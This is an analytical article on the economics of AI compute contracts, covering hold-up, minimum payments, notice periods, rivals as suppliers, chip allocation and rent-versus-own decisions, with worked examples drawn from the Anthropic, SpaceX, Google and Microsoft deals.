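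Thompson's preferred remedy is for the big chip buyers to help make Samsung or Intel a real alternative to TSMC. A second foundry would add plants of its own, and shortages would cost TSMC more because customers it turned away might not return. In the example, if each unit the supplier failed to deliver also cost it 1 in later orders, Cu would rise from 2 to 3 and the supplier would build 150 units instead of 140.

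Switching from TSMC to another chipmaker is a slow and risky remedy for the first customer to try it. Wei says a customer needs two or three years to learn to use a new process fully, then another one or two years after its product is approved to reach large volumes. The chip may also turn out worse than TSMC's version.

Chip designers also face a free-rider problem. Suppose a second foundry would be worth $40 million to each of six designers, but the first to use it must spend $100 million on redesign and delays. The six would gain $240 million in total, but none would spend $100 million alone to gain $40 million.

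Some companies have nevertheless started to look beyond TSMC. Tesla has placed its AI5 and AI6 chips with both Samsung and TSMC, and Samsung's foundry is now part of Nvidia's data-centre supply chain, according to Chiam and colleagues. Nvidia agreed in September 2025 to invest $5 billion in Intel, but didn't commit to using its factories. Cloud companies that design their own accelerators still depend on TSMC, since Google's and Amazon's latest chips also use its 3-nanometre process.

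Finding a second supplier is easier for packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a finished accelerator. Nvidia has used the American firm Amkor for some of this work, and Google and Amazon are adopting Intel's packaging technology to different degrees. Wei welcomes the competition, because a shortage of packaging limits how many wafers TSMC can sell.

Terafab could combine a customer's money with TSMC's skill. Wei said in October that several kinds of partnership were possible, as long as TSMC ran the factory. If Musk's side paid for the plant and bore the risk that it would stand idle, TSMC would have much less to lose by making more chips.

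## Writing a supply contract

A lab's promise to buy helps a supplier only if the lab has to keep it. The lab, in turn, needs to know that the supplier won't raise the price once the lab depends on its machines. The supplier invests in a building and chips, and the lab invests in rewriting its software to run on them. Each is then exposed to hold-up, where the other side demands better terms, so they do better to agree on how to divide the profit before they invest.

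In 1978, the economists Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian illustrated hold-up with the example of a printing press. A publisher rents the press for $5,500 a day, but no other publisher would pay more than $3,500. Once the owner has bought and installed the press, the publisher can threaten to leave and push the rent down by almost $2,000 a day. Oliver Williamson added that a customer may have many suppliers to choose from before it signs, but few afterwards, because by then it has fitted its business to one of them.

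Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore explained why a contract can't remove the problem entirely. Nobody can list every event that might matter over ten years, and when something unlisted happens, whoever holds the control right decides what to do. In their models, this does harm before any dispute arises, because a company that expects to lose part of the return on an investment invests less, or not at all.

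### Agreeing on a price before investing

Suppose a lab can spend 40 on adapting its software to one supplier's chips. Using the chips would then be worth 100 to the lab and would cost the supplier 30. Without a deal, the lab has an alternative worth 20 and the supplier has nothing. The deal is worth 70 to them together, 50 more than they would have without it.

If the two companies bargain after the lab has spent its 40, and they split the gain of 50 equally, the lab gets its 20 plus 25, or 45. After subtracting the investment, it has 5. It would have had 20 without investing, so it doesn't invest, although investing would have raised the two companies' total from 20 to 30.

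Any price between 30 and 40, agreed before the lab invests, solves this. At 35, the lab gets 25 and the supplier gets 5, so both are better off than without the deal. The lab could also protect itself by keeping its software portable. Suppose the adapted software also ran on other chips, raising the value of the lab's alternative to 50. Bargaining after the investment would then leave the lab with 20 after subtracting its investment, so it would no longer lose by investing.

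Now suppose the supplier makes the investment, spending 40 on a data hall that suits only this lab. The other numbers stay the same. If the two companies bargain after the hall is finished, the supplier gets 25, which doesn't cover the 40. It therefore needs a higher price, fixed in advance.

| | Lab adapts its software | Supplier builds for one lab |
|---|---|---|
| Price if they bargain afterwards | 55 | 55 |
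| Lab's result, after any investment | 5 | 45 |
| Supplier's result, after any investment | 25 | −15 |
| Does anyone invest? | No | No |
| Fixed prices that would work | 30 to 40 | 70 to 80 |

A fixed price works only if the contract's other clauses hold both sides to it. If the supplier agrees to 35 but can cancel once the lab has adapted its software, it can go back to asking for 55. The supplier with the new data hall is just as exposed if the lab can leave.

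### Length and minimum payment

A long contract protects whichever side has invested more in the relationship. It also protects the lab if rents later rise, and the supplier if they fall. But both may be stuck with a deal that no longer suits them, so a lab may be willing to pay extra for a shorter one.

For example, suppose capacity costs 10 a month on a three-year contract and 13 a month on one that the lab can leave after a year. The three-year contract costs 360 whatever happens. The flexible one costs 468 if the lab stays for three years, but only 156 if it leaves after one. The flexible contract is cheaper on average if the lab puts its chance of leaving after a year above about 35%.

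Anthropic paid for this kind of flexibility when it bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026. Its amended prospectus, filed on 2 November, says this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. The prospectus lists the short-term compute as one of two main reasons for the quarter's $567 million operating loss, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

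A long contract gives the supplier little protection without a minimum payment, because the customer could sign for ten years, use nothing and pay nothing. A take-or-pay clause sets that minimum, which protects the supplier and its lenders, but the minimum shouldn't always equal the full price. Suppose the supplier that built the data hall agreed on a price of 75. If the lab stops using the hall, the supplier saves its running costs of 30, so a payment of 45 leaves it no worse off. With a minimum of 45, the lab will leave only for an alternative worth more than 70, which is also what the hall produces after running costs. With a minimum of 75, the lab would stay until it found an alternative worth more than 100, and the two companies would waste money running a hall that was no longer the best option. If the supplier could find another tenant, the right minimum would be lower than 45. Scott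 Masten and Keith Crocker made a similar argument about minimum payments in natural-gas contracts in 1985.

Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft all set minimum spending. Anthropic owes these minimums "regardless of actual usage", according to the prospectus, as quoted in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference, with some adjustments and exceptions. The amounts below come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and the SpaceX terms come from *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

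| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Period | Average per year | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | If Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the problem |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | If Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | If Microsoft does the same; it can also cancel capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
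| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | About $37 billion at full delivery | On 90 days' notice, after fixed periods ending in January and March 2027; SpaceX can leave on the same terms |

The three minimums add up to $276.2 billion, about 31% of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed in total, almost all of it for compute and infrastructure. They average about $34 billion a year. The annual rent for SpaceX's machines is higher than that, so it will be one of Anthropic's largest bills, and those machines are the capacity Anthropic could lose soonest.

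These commitments have helped Anthropic so far. In the first half of 2025 it spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure. A year later it spent 55% of its revenue, because sales had grown faster than the cost of the capacity it had already reserved. If sales fell, a fixed bill would take up a larger share of revenue. A lab could limit some of the damage by using spare compute for research, but that research wouldn't earn enough that year to cover the bill.

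### Price changes

A fixed price protects the lab if the supplier's costs rise. In the example of the data hall, a price of 75 gives the supplier a profit of 5, but if its running costs rise from 30 to 45, it loses 10. The supplier might therefore ask for a clause that passes its electricity bill on to the lab. This would protect the supplier but give it little reason to save electricity. Linking the price to a public index of electricity prices is better, because the supplier can then keep whatever it saves.

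A badly chosen price formula can itself lead to hold-up. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years at cost plus 17.6%. Klein, Crawford and Alchian argued that when demand for closed cars grew unexpectedly, the contract let Fisher profit at GM's expense until GM bought the company in 1926. Ronald Coase later disputed that Fisher had held GM up, so the case is safer to use as an illustration than as proof.

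Rents for accelerators can also change quickly, so a clause could link the price to the market, perhaps with a limit on how far it may move each year. The supplier could then charge more in a shortage and the lab would pay less in a glut, while the limit would keep either from losing too much. Anthropic expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for additional TPU capacity delivered between 2028 and 2031, depending partly on pricing and on how much capacity arrives. According to Zinner, Anthropic leaves this estimate out of its table of commitments.

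### Late delivery

A customer waiting for a data centre may have turned down other capacity, or promised its own customers a service it can't yet provide. Contracts often let the customer cancel if delivery is late. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month until mid-2029, but could terminate if SpaceX didn't deliver the Nvidia chips by 30 September 2026, after a one-month grace period, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026). *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, adds that Google could instead accept fewer chips at a lower fee.

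A right to cancel gives a customer little protection in a shortage, because the customer wants the machines and may not find any elsewhere. The customer is better off with a payment for each month of delay, or with the right to keep what has arrived and pay less. Anthropic can cancel undelivered parts of the Microsoft contract, so it at least won't owe rent for capacity that doesn't exist.

The supplier needs protection too, because customers sometimes cause the delay. IREN, a neocloud, postponed some capacity for Microsoft after Microsoft asked for changes to the network design. 张 reports that this capacity, which should bring IREN more than $4 billion a year, slipped from the end of 2026 to January and might slip to the end of February. A contract can move the delivery date, or start the rent on the original date, whenever the customer changes its specifications.

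Some suppliers promise capacity that they don't yet have the means to build. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments either depend on conditions, such as the supplier finding money, a site or regulatory approval, or fall under contracts that one side can terminate. Nscale, a British neocloud, has promised only its "best efforts" to obtain financing. If another supplier, Lambda, doesn't secure a lease on a facility, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to it ends. If these deals fail, Anthropic doesn't have to pay, but it also doesn't get the compute.

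### Ageing hardware

Chips lose value as faster ones appear, and the contract determines who bears the loss. Suppose a supplier buys chips for 100 and earns 30 a year from them after running costs. Ignoring interest, a three-year contract brings in 90, so the supplier has only 10 left to recover afterwards. A two-year contract brings in 60, leaving 40 to recover. If the old chips then earn only 15 a year, recovering the 40 takes more than two and a half years, and the chips may have broken down by then. A longer contract therefore protects the supplier from the chips' loss of value, at the customer's expense.

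In 2023 Microsoft rented servers from Oracle, a competitor, to run the AI version of its Bing search engine. By late 2026 the chips were an older generation and no longer met Microsoft's specifications. Microsoft declined to renew the contract and spent several months turning the machines off, according to a Bloomberg story carried in Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026). This didn't break the contract, but it left Oracle to find another use for the chips.

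Oracle may not suffer much. It said in September that customers were renewing contracts for four-year-old GPUs at prices 20% above the original deals. The company has an interest in publicising its best renewals, so others may have gone less well. But old chips can still suit a customer that needs computing power now and doesn't care which generation it uses, so the market rent for them can rise even as they become less useful to another customer.

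ServerNews' *Microsoft выходит из соглашения с Oracle по аренде вычислительных мощностей* (2026) reports that Microsoft's rental commitments to neoclouds have grown from $60 billion to $80 billion in a year. But Microsoft has become more selective. *消息称微软不再续签甲骨文 AI 算力租赁协议* (杨, 2026) reports that some Microsoft managers are unhappy about high prices and late projects, and that the company has withdrawn from several projects it thought too risky.

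A customer worried about ageing hardware can ask for the right to exchange its chips for newer ones at an agreed price. It can also commit to spending a certain amount instead of renting particular machines. Anthropic has committed to spending a minimum amount with Amazon over ten years, which is longer than it will probably want to use any one chip. Such a commitment protects Anthropic only if the contract also limits what Amazon can charge for the next generation of chips.

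### SpaceX's short exit

A right to cancel favours whichever side can replace the other faster, even when both sides have it. That is usually the supplier in a shortage and the customer in a glut.

SpaceX's May 2026 prospectus priced its Colossus deal with Anthropic at $1.25 billion a month, which would have brought in almost $45 billion by May 2029, but either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reports that Elon Musk then wrote that it was really a 180-day lease. By June SpaceX had revised the prospectus to say that neither side could give notice during the first three months, which together with the 90 days' notice make up Musk's 180 days. The Next Web calculates that these terms guaranteed SpaceX at most $7.5 billion.

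The deal then grew. A confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus put it at up to $84.5 billion, according to a Reuters report cited by 龙 in *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍*. The public prospectus in October put it at $120.5 billion.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent at full delivery | $1.25 billion a month | About $3.1 billion a month |
| Largest possible total | About $44–46 billion | $120.5 billion |
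| Either side can first give notice | After three months | After January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

Much of the higher rent presumably pays for more chips, although the price per chip may have changed too. Both companies also gained a longer period without the risk of cancellation. Even so, Anthropic has to pay only a fraction of the $120.5 billion. It expects all the capacity to be running in December 2026, and one agreement could then end as early as April 2027 and the other as early as the end of May. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would have paid between $12 billion and $19 billion from December until those dates, depending on how the rent is divided between the two agreements.

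Musk said that the short term was SpaceX's request, because it might need the compute back. The short term also let SpaceX ask for more money if rents rose. "It may be renewed at a lower price, the same price, a higher price", he wrote in a post reported by Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

The exit also helped SpaceX keep the contracts private. When it was preparing to list its shares, the US securities regulator asked whether it had considered publishing its agreements with Anthropic. Companies have to publish a contract if their business substantially depends on it. SpaceX replied that its business didn't substantially depend on the agreements, partly because either side could leave on 90 days' notice, and added that it could easily find other customers for the capacity during the shortage. It said it had negotiated the exit partly for flexibility, so avoiding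 disclosure may have been only a side benefit.

Its argument has become harder to make. One unnamed customer provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, or about $5.0 billion, and Bloomberg has reported that the customer is Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors point out that Anthropic spent about the same amount on short-term compute that quarter, but neither company's filings confirm that this money went to SpaceX.

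### Three months' notice and a year to replace

Suppose SpaceX gave notice and Anthropic needed 12 months to find equivalent capacity. Anthropic would have SpaceX's machines for three of those months and be short of compute for the other nine. At the current rent of $3.1 billion a month, the missing compute would be worth about $27.9 billion.

The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thinks SpaceX could exploit this gap. He said in November that if capacity became scarcer, SpaceX could cancel and then offer a new contract at two to three times the price, which Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept. He was assuming that newly elected Democratic governors would slow the construction of data centres, which hasn't happened yet. Musk replied that the clause works both ways, because SpaceX's revenue would fall if compute became cheap and plentiful. 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026)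 reports both comments.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that it would pay up to roughly 1.7 times its current rent to keep the machines, a large increase but less than Palihapitiya suggested. In the third quarter it spent 58 cents on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue, so it took in about $1.72 for each dollar spent. At that rate, losing the machines for nine months would cost it about $48 billion in sales. The true limit would be lower if Anthropic could cut its least valuable work or delay some research, and higher if customers it turned away never came back.

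SpaceX also has a reputation to protect. It rents computing power to Google and to Reflection AI, a smaller lab, on similar terms. If it tripled Anthropic's rent, those customers would expect the same treatment and might look for other suppliers. Musk publicly promised not to leave Anthropic "hanging" and to provide "a reasonable off-ramp", but a public statement protects Anthropic much less than a contract clause would.

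Anthropic could better protect itself by negotiating 12 months' notice from SpaceX while keeping its own notice at three months, but it would probably have to pay a higher rent. It could also arrange replacements before either side gives notice. Anthropic says it plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated data centres open. That could leave a gap, because SpaceX can give notice early in 2027, while Anthropic expects nearly all of its payments under the conditional contracts to fall due after September. Its firm contracts with the large cloud companies should fill some of the gap.

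The advantage may already be moving towards the customers. Shaw (2026), in *Elon Musk Spacex Google Computing Deal*, reports that SpaceX cut its asking prices in early December and that Anthropic returned a batch of older chips, but gives no source for either claim. According to Anthropic's filing, it couldn't cancel the SpaceX agreements before January, so if it did return chips, it may have rented them under another contract, or SpaceX may have agreed to take them back. If rents do fall, SpaceX will also risk a gap between tenants. If it received three months' notice and needed six months from then to find a new tenant, it would lose three months' rent, or about $9.3 billion.

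### Customers who can leave sooner

Anthropic has committed to pay its suppliers much more than its customers have committed to pay it. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, often with no obligation to keep buying. At the end of June its customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, according to Kahn. That is roughly two months' revenue at the third quarter's rate, and about 4% of the minimum payments Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

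Anthropic can cover the difference for some time. It expects to pay $69.8 billion under its commitments in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, before any money from its stock-market listing.

Anthropic is less exposed than a supplier with a single large tenant, because more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year and losing any one of them would do little harm. But they could all cut back at once in a recession, or if a competitor released a better or cheaper model, and Anthropic would still owe the same minimum payments.

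Anthropic has started to offer businesses lower prices if they sign non-cancellable contracts for several years with a minimum spend, which gives it the same protection that its own suppliers demand. Customers have good reason to hesitate, since they would have to keep paying even if another company released a better model. The discount needed to persuade them leaves Anthropic with less revenue per customer to pay for its compute.

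## Dividing scarce capacity when the supplier is also a rival

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX all rent compute to Anthropic and also develop their own AI models. Each supplier can rent an accelerator out, run its own products on it, or give it to its researchers. Whichever it chooses, it gives up what the chip would have earned in the better of the other two uses.

Suppose a chip earns 4 a month when rented out and 10 when it runs the supplier's own product, as long as customers are waiting for that product. Using it for research has a one-in-ten chance of earning 60, or 6 on average. Renting the chip out means giving up 10, so the supplier would turn away any tenant offering less than that, whether or not the tenant was a competitor.

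### When it pays to refuse a rival

The choice changes if nobody is waiting for the supplier's product and its researchers have all the chips they can use. Without a tenant, the chip would stand idle. But a rival would use it to serve customers, some of whom would otherwise have bought from the supplier. Refusing the rival pays if

d × M > m

where m is the supplier's margin from renting, M is its margin on its own product, and d is the share of the rival's lost sales that would come to the supplier. With m = 4 and M = 10, the supplier rents to the rival if d is 0.3, because refusing would bring in 3 and cost 4. If d is 0.5, refusing would bring in 5, so the supplier refuses.

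If the rival could get half the capacity elsewhere, it would lose only half the sales, and the supplier would gain only 2.5 from refusing, instead of 5. The rival could also offer a little more than 5 in rent, if the chip is worth that much to it. A supplier therefore often has more reason to charge a rival extra than to turn it away.

A shortage makes refusal more attractive. Suppose d is only 0.1, but another tenant, which doesn't compete with the supplier, would pay 4 for the chip. If the supplier refuses the rival, it can use a tenth of the chip's time to serve the customers who switch and rent the other nine tenths to that tenant. That earns 1 + 3.6 = 4.6, so the rival now has to pay more than 4.6 to get the chip.

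Besides raising the price, a supplier can deliver late or supply older chips. A delay can be profitable even when an outright refusal isn't. Suppose d is 0.6 for the three months after the supplier launches a new model, while customers are choosing between products, and 0.3 for the rest of the year.

| Supplier's choice | First three months | Other nine months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent from the start | 12 | 36 | 48 |
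| Refuse all year | 18 | 27 | 45 |
| Deliver three months late | 18 | 36 | 54 |

Besides a payment for late delivery, a rival that expects this can ask for a named generation of chip.

A deliberate delay is hard to tell apart from an ordinary shortage. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google had limited Meta's use of its Gemini models because demand exceeded capacity, and that Meta had told its staff to conserve tokens, the units of text that models process. *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) also attributes the limits to a lack of compute. But Google and Meta compete in both advertising and AI models, so Google might also have had a motive to restrict Meta's access. A better test would be whether Google imposed similar limits on large customers that don't compete with it.

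### Microsoft puts its own products first

On an earnings call in January 2026, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that new accelerators go first to the company's Copilot assistants and then to research, and that Azure, its cloud business, gets "the remainder", according to Microsoft's transcript (2026). Azure had grown by 39% that quarter. Hood said its growth "would have been over 40" if it had received all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters.

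That is a difference of more than one percentage point. Azure's revenue grew 41% to more than $100 billion in the year to June 2026, so it had averaged about $18 billion a quarter the year before. Each extra point of growth was therefore worth roughly $180 million a quarter. Hood didn't say how far above 40% Azure's growth would have been, so the forgone revenue could be several times that.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company didn't want to maximise just one of its businesses and was allocating capacity for long-term value. This makes sense if a GPU earns more over the years serving Copilot customers than it would in Azure. Microsoft's accounts don't show profit per GPU for each use, so investors can't check whether it does.

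Some of Azure's largest customers don't have to wait for leftover capacity. Hood said that their GPU contracts covered the chips' entire useful life. Customers that haven't reserved capacity are more exposed, because Microsoft can still give the next batch of chips to Copilot.

By July, Azure's growth had reached 43% and demand still exceeded capacity. Microsoft (2026) told investors that it had quickly sold the extra capacity its engineers freed up during the quarter, so reserving a GPU for Copilot probably still meant losing an Azure sale. Paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot had grown from 15 million to more than 30 million in six months.

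### Google promises its lab first call

Google gives its own AI lab priority when it allocates its TPU chips. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said in July 2026 that the first priority for TPUs was competing at the frontier of AI development, as reported in CRN's *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise* (2026). After that, Google mainly uses the chips to serve its own models to consumers and businesses. It is increasingly putting TPUs in other companies' data centres for customers who want only computing power.

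Pichai said in October that this meant "forgoing short-term revenues", and that a new customer would find it "incredibly difficult" to get capacity for 2027. But EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026) notes that he didn't say how much revenue Google was forgoing or how much capacity research received.

Some former Google researchers describe a less generous system. *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried in The Star, reports that Andrew Dai left to found a company after concluding that he couldn't get enough compute to build AI that was better at understanding images. He also said that a large training run in 2024 had made Google pause some research projects for about three months. Founders may be inclined to criticise their old employer. But Anna Goldie, another founder,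 said Google had offered her more compute to stay, which suggests it could find some when it wanted to. In practice, "first call" seems to favour training the next Gemini model over the rest of the lab's research.

Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* that Google's cloud business has won the contest for chips. They estimate that Google is selling Anthropic more than 20% of the TPUs it ships between mid-2026 and the end of 2027, in addition to the TPUs it rents to Anthropic. In August they put DeepMind's chances of returning to the frontier at zero. That forecast looks wrong, since Gemini 4 is now among the strongest public models, but their estimate of who gets the chips may still be right.

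Pichai and his critics could be describing the same system. Google plans its capacity two to three years ahead, and DeepMind can have first claim on whatever Google hasn't yet promised to anyone. Once Google commits chips to Anthropic under a long contract, DeepMind can no longer use them. Kan and colleagues complain about this and contrast Google with SpaceX and Meta, which they say rent out spare capacity on terms that let them take it back.

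The refusal test helps explain why Google sells to Anthropic anyway. A customer who can't get enough capacity on Anthropic's Claude may switch to OpenAI instead of Gemini, so d is probably well below 1. The sales are also very large. Kan and colleagues expect Google Cloud to be earning more than $73 billion a year from other companies' AI work by the end of 2027, plus $120 billion from selling TPUs. They estimate that Gemini was earning $12 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, has called selling to Anthropic a natural consequence of being a "platform company".

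Google Cloud had more than 100 significant TPU customers by October and now offers TPU systems for customers' own data centres, according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026). This saves Google land and power, but not chips. Google could give a rented TPU to DeepMind when the lease ends, but it can't do that with one it has sold.

Google also rents capacity from others to serve its large customers. StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the July earnings call, reports that managers accepted the high short-term cost because they expected a good long-term return. One of the suppliers is SpaceX, so Google is paying the owner of a rival lab for compute while giving its own lab priority access to TPUs.

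### Why SpaceX rented Colossus to a competitor

Anthropic badly needed the machines. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold growth but grew at an annualised rate of 80 times in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Even paying users faced message caps, tighter limits at peak hours, and restrictions on how long they could use Claude Code, its programming tool. After agreeing to rent Colossus 1, Anthropic promised higher Claude Code limits and said it would stop tightening limits at peak hours for Pro and Max subscribers.

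The shortage partly reflected Anthropic's own priorities. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that serving customers took less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, and that most of the rest went to research and development. Anthropic could have eased the limits by slowing its research, but would have risked falling behind on its next model.

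SpaceX had less use for the site. Elon Musk wrote that he was happy to lease it because his lab had already moved its training to the newer Colossus 2 (Willison, 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*).

Colossus 1 was also awkward for training because it mixed three kinds of Nvidia chip, with roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s, according to an analysis by the investment bank Mirae Asset. When many chips train one model together, the faster ones have to wait at each step for the slowest. Answering users' questions doesn't require such close coordination, so the mixture mattered less to Anthropic. The lab reportedly used only 11% of its chips' potential, compared with 40% or more at Meta and Google. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* attributes this to the mixture. Axios is more cautious, because weak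 demand for Musk's Grok models could also explain some of it. The lab could presumably have trained a model on the 150,000 H100s alone, so the mixture is unlikely to be the whole reason.

The timing also suited SpaceX, which was about to sell shares to the public. A tenant would bring in revenue and help it avoid writing down the value of idle chips. Mirae Asset estimated that Colossus 1 could earn $5–6 billion a year, about enough to cover the lab's losses. Anthropic's actual rent, which also covered capacity at Colossus 2, was much higher.

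None of this fully explains why SpaceX also rented out part of Colossus 2, where it was training its next model, Grok 5, according to the prospectus text quoted by Willison (2026). WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year* reports that SpaceX said it had enough capacity for its own models and its tenants. If so, the only remaining reason to refuse was to hold Anthropic back, and that would have brought SpaceX little. Grok had few users, so most people who gave up on Claude would probably have switched to a rival other than Grok. In the earlier example, if one in twenty had chosen Grok, refusing would have earned SpaceX 0.5 and cost it 4. Many of the others might have gone to OpenAI, which Musk was suing at the time.

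That could change if Grok became more popular or SpaceX needed more chips for training. According to *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026), SpaceX tells investors in the prospectus that it can move the capacity back to its own projects. Musk also claimed the right to take it back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison assumes that Musk himself would decide what counts as harm, and sees this as a new supply risk for Anthropic. SpaceX may not need such a right, because the short notice period already lets it end the deal without giving a reason.

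### Who gets Nvidia's chips

Nvidia sells most of its chips rather than renting them out, but it still competes with its largest customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft design their own accelerators, and Nvidia has built a cloud service. Nvidia therefore has a reason to favour neoclouds, most of which have no chips of their own to switch to.

Suppose Nvidia earns 30 on a chip whoever buys it. If there is a 90% chance that a neocloud will buy another next year, and a 60% chance that a hyperscaler will, the neocloud's future business is worth 27 in expected profit and the hyperscaler's 18. Nvidia would rather sell a scarce chip to the neocloud, unless the hyperscaler pays at least 9 more. But if Nvidia favours neoclouds too much, the hyperscalers, which provide a large part of its revenue, will move to their own chips faster.

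Several investors and analysts say that Nvidia favoured neoclouds during the H100 shortage of 2023 and 2024. David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, wrote that Nvidia was competing with its biggest customers by "directing chip supply to new entrants like Coreweave" (Cahn, in *The AI Supply Chain Tug of War*). Sacra's *CoreWeave Nvidia access advantage* cites industry reporting that Nvidia steered scarce H100s to CoreWeave and another neocloud, Lambda. Nvidia had also invested in CoreWeave, whose revenue rose from $15.8 million in 2022 to $1.9 billion in 2024, according to Activant Capital. In June 2026, CoreWeave became the first company to get one of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems running, according to I/O Fund.

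This evidence of favouritism is suggestive but indirect. CoreWeave might have received chips early because it ordered early, or because it could install them quickly. Nvidia also did not leave the largest companies severely short of chips. Their share of the world's AI compute has grown since early 2024, although some of that growth came from their own chips. To show favouritism, an investigator would need to compare the order and delivery dates of similar purchases, and check whether each buyer had a building ready.

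Neoclouds can also be selective about their customers. By early 2026 chip production had become the main limit on supply, and some neoclouds were asking customers on one-year rentals to pay up to 100% of the contract in advance, according to SemiAnalysis. A small company without the cash may not get the chips, even if it would make good use of them.

### What a supplier can learn about its rival

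A cloud company knows how many chips a tenant rents and how heavily it uses them, even without reading the tenant's data. A long training run tends to keep thousands of chips busy day and night, while demand from users rises and falls over the day. A supplier with its own lab could use these patterns to guess when a rival will launch a model, then bring forward its own launch or cut its prices. Anthropic lists this kind of risk in its prospectus.

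Cloud companies offer "confidential computing", which uses encryption built into the hardware to hide a customer's data and model from the operator, even while the chips are working on them. The operator still knows how many chips the customer is using. A contract can forbid the supplier from passing this information to its own AI lab and allow an outside auditor to check, but a leak between two colleagues would be hard to prove. The customer can also divide its work among several suppliers, so that each sees only part of its chip use.

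A lab has to share some of its plans with suppliers, because they need its forecasts to decide how much to build. Google already knows roughly how many TPUs Anthropic wants for years ahead. If Anthropic hid its plans, it would learn less about what Google could deliver and might end up short of chips. A sensible compromise is to give forecasts only to the supplier's capacity planners, and to bar those planners from working on the supplier's AI models or setting the models' prices.

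Businesses that use AI models have a similar worry about the labs. Nadella said in July that models should not extract a company's knowledge for someone else's benefit. He recommends that companies keep their records and the software that directs the AI separate from any one model, so that they can change models without losing either. Following this advice makes a company less dependent on labs such as OpenAI or Anthropic, but it may make the company more dependent on Microsoft, which sells the platform where it wants customers to keep both.

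## Choosing between renting and owning

An AI lab can buy its own machines if it worries that a cloud provider might charge too much, withhold computing capacity or learn confidential information. But it then pays for the machines even when they are idle, so the choice depends largely on how much of the time it can keep them in use.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a unit of capacity costs a lab 60 a year to own, whether or not the lab uses it. Renting the unit costs 100 for a full year, but the lab pays only for the time it uses. Renting is cheaper if the unit is busy half the time, since the rent is then 50, but owning is cheaper if it is busy 80% of the time, since the rent is then 80. The break-even point is the yearly cost of owning divided by the full-year rental price, which here is 60%. The lab should own the capacity it expects to use more than 60% of the time and rent the rest.

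Most labs should therefore own some of their computing capacity and rent the rest. If a lab's demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 100 and 200 units, its first 100 units are always busy and the 140th is busy 60% of the time. If 60% is the break-even point between owning and renting, the lab should own 140 units and rent any more it needs.

| Units owned | Cost of owning | Average rent for the rest | Total |
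|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| 100 | 6,000 | 5,000 | 11,000 |
| 140 | 8,400 | 1,800 | 10,200 |
| 200 | 12,000 | 0 | 12,000 |

The rule assumes that the lab can always find capacity to rent. In a shortage, the rent might rise to 150, which lowers the break-even to 40%, or there might be no capacity at any price. The cost of owning is uncertain too. The 60 a year could come from buying chips for 200, using them for four years and spending 10 a year to run them. If better chips made them obsolete after two and a half years, owning would cost 90 a year and, at the original rent, would be cheaper than renting only above 90% use.

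Idle time strongly affects cost. Matsuoka cites research in which producing a million tokens on the same Nvidia chip cost from $0.21 to $15.25, depending on how heavily customers used it.

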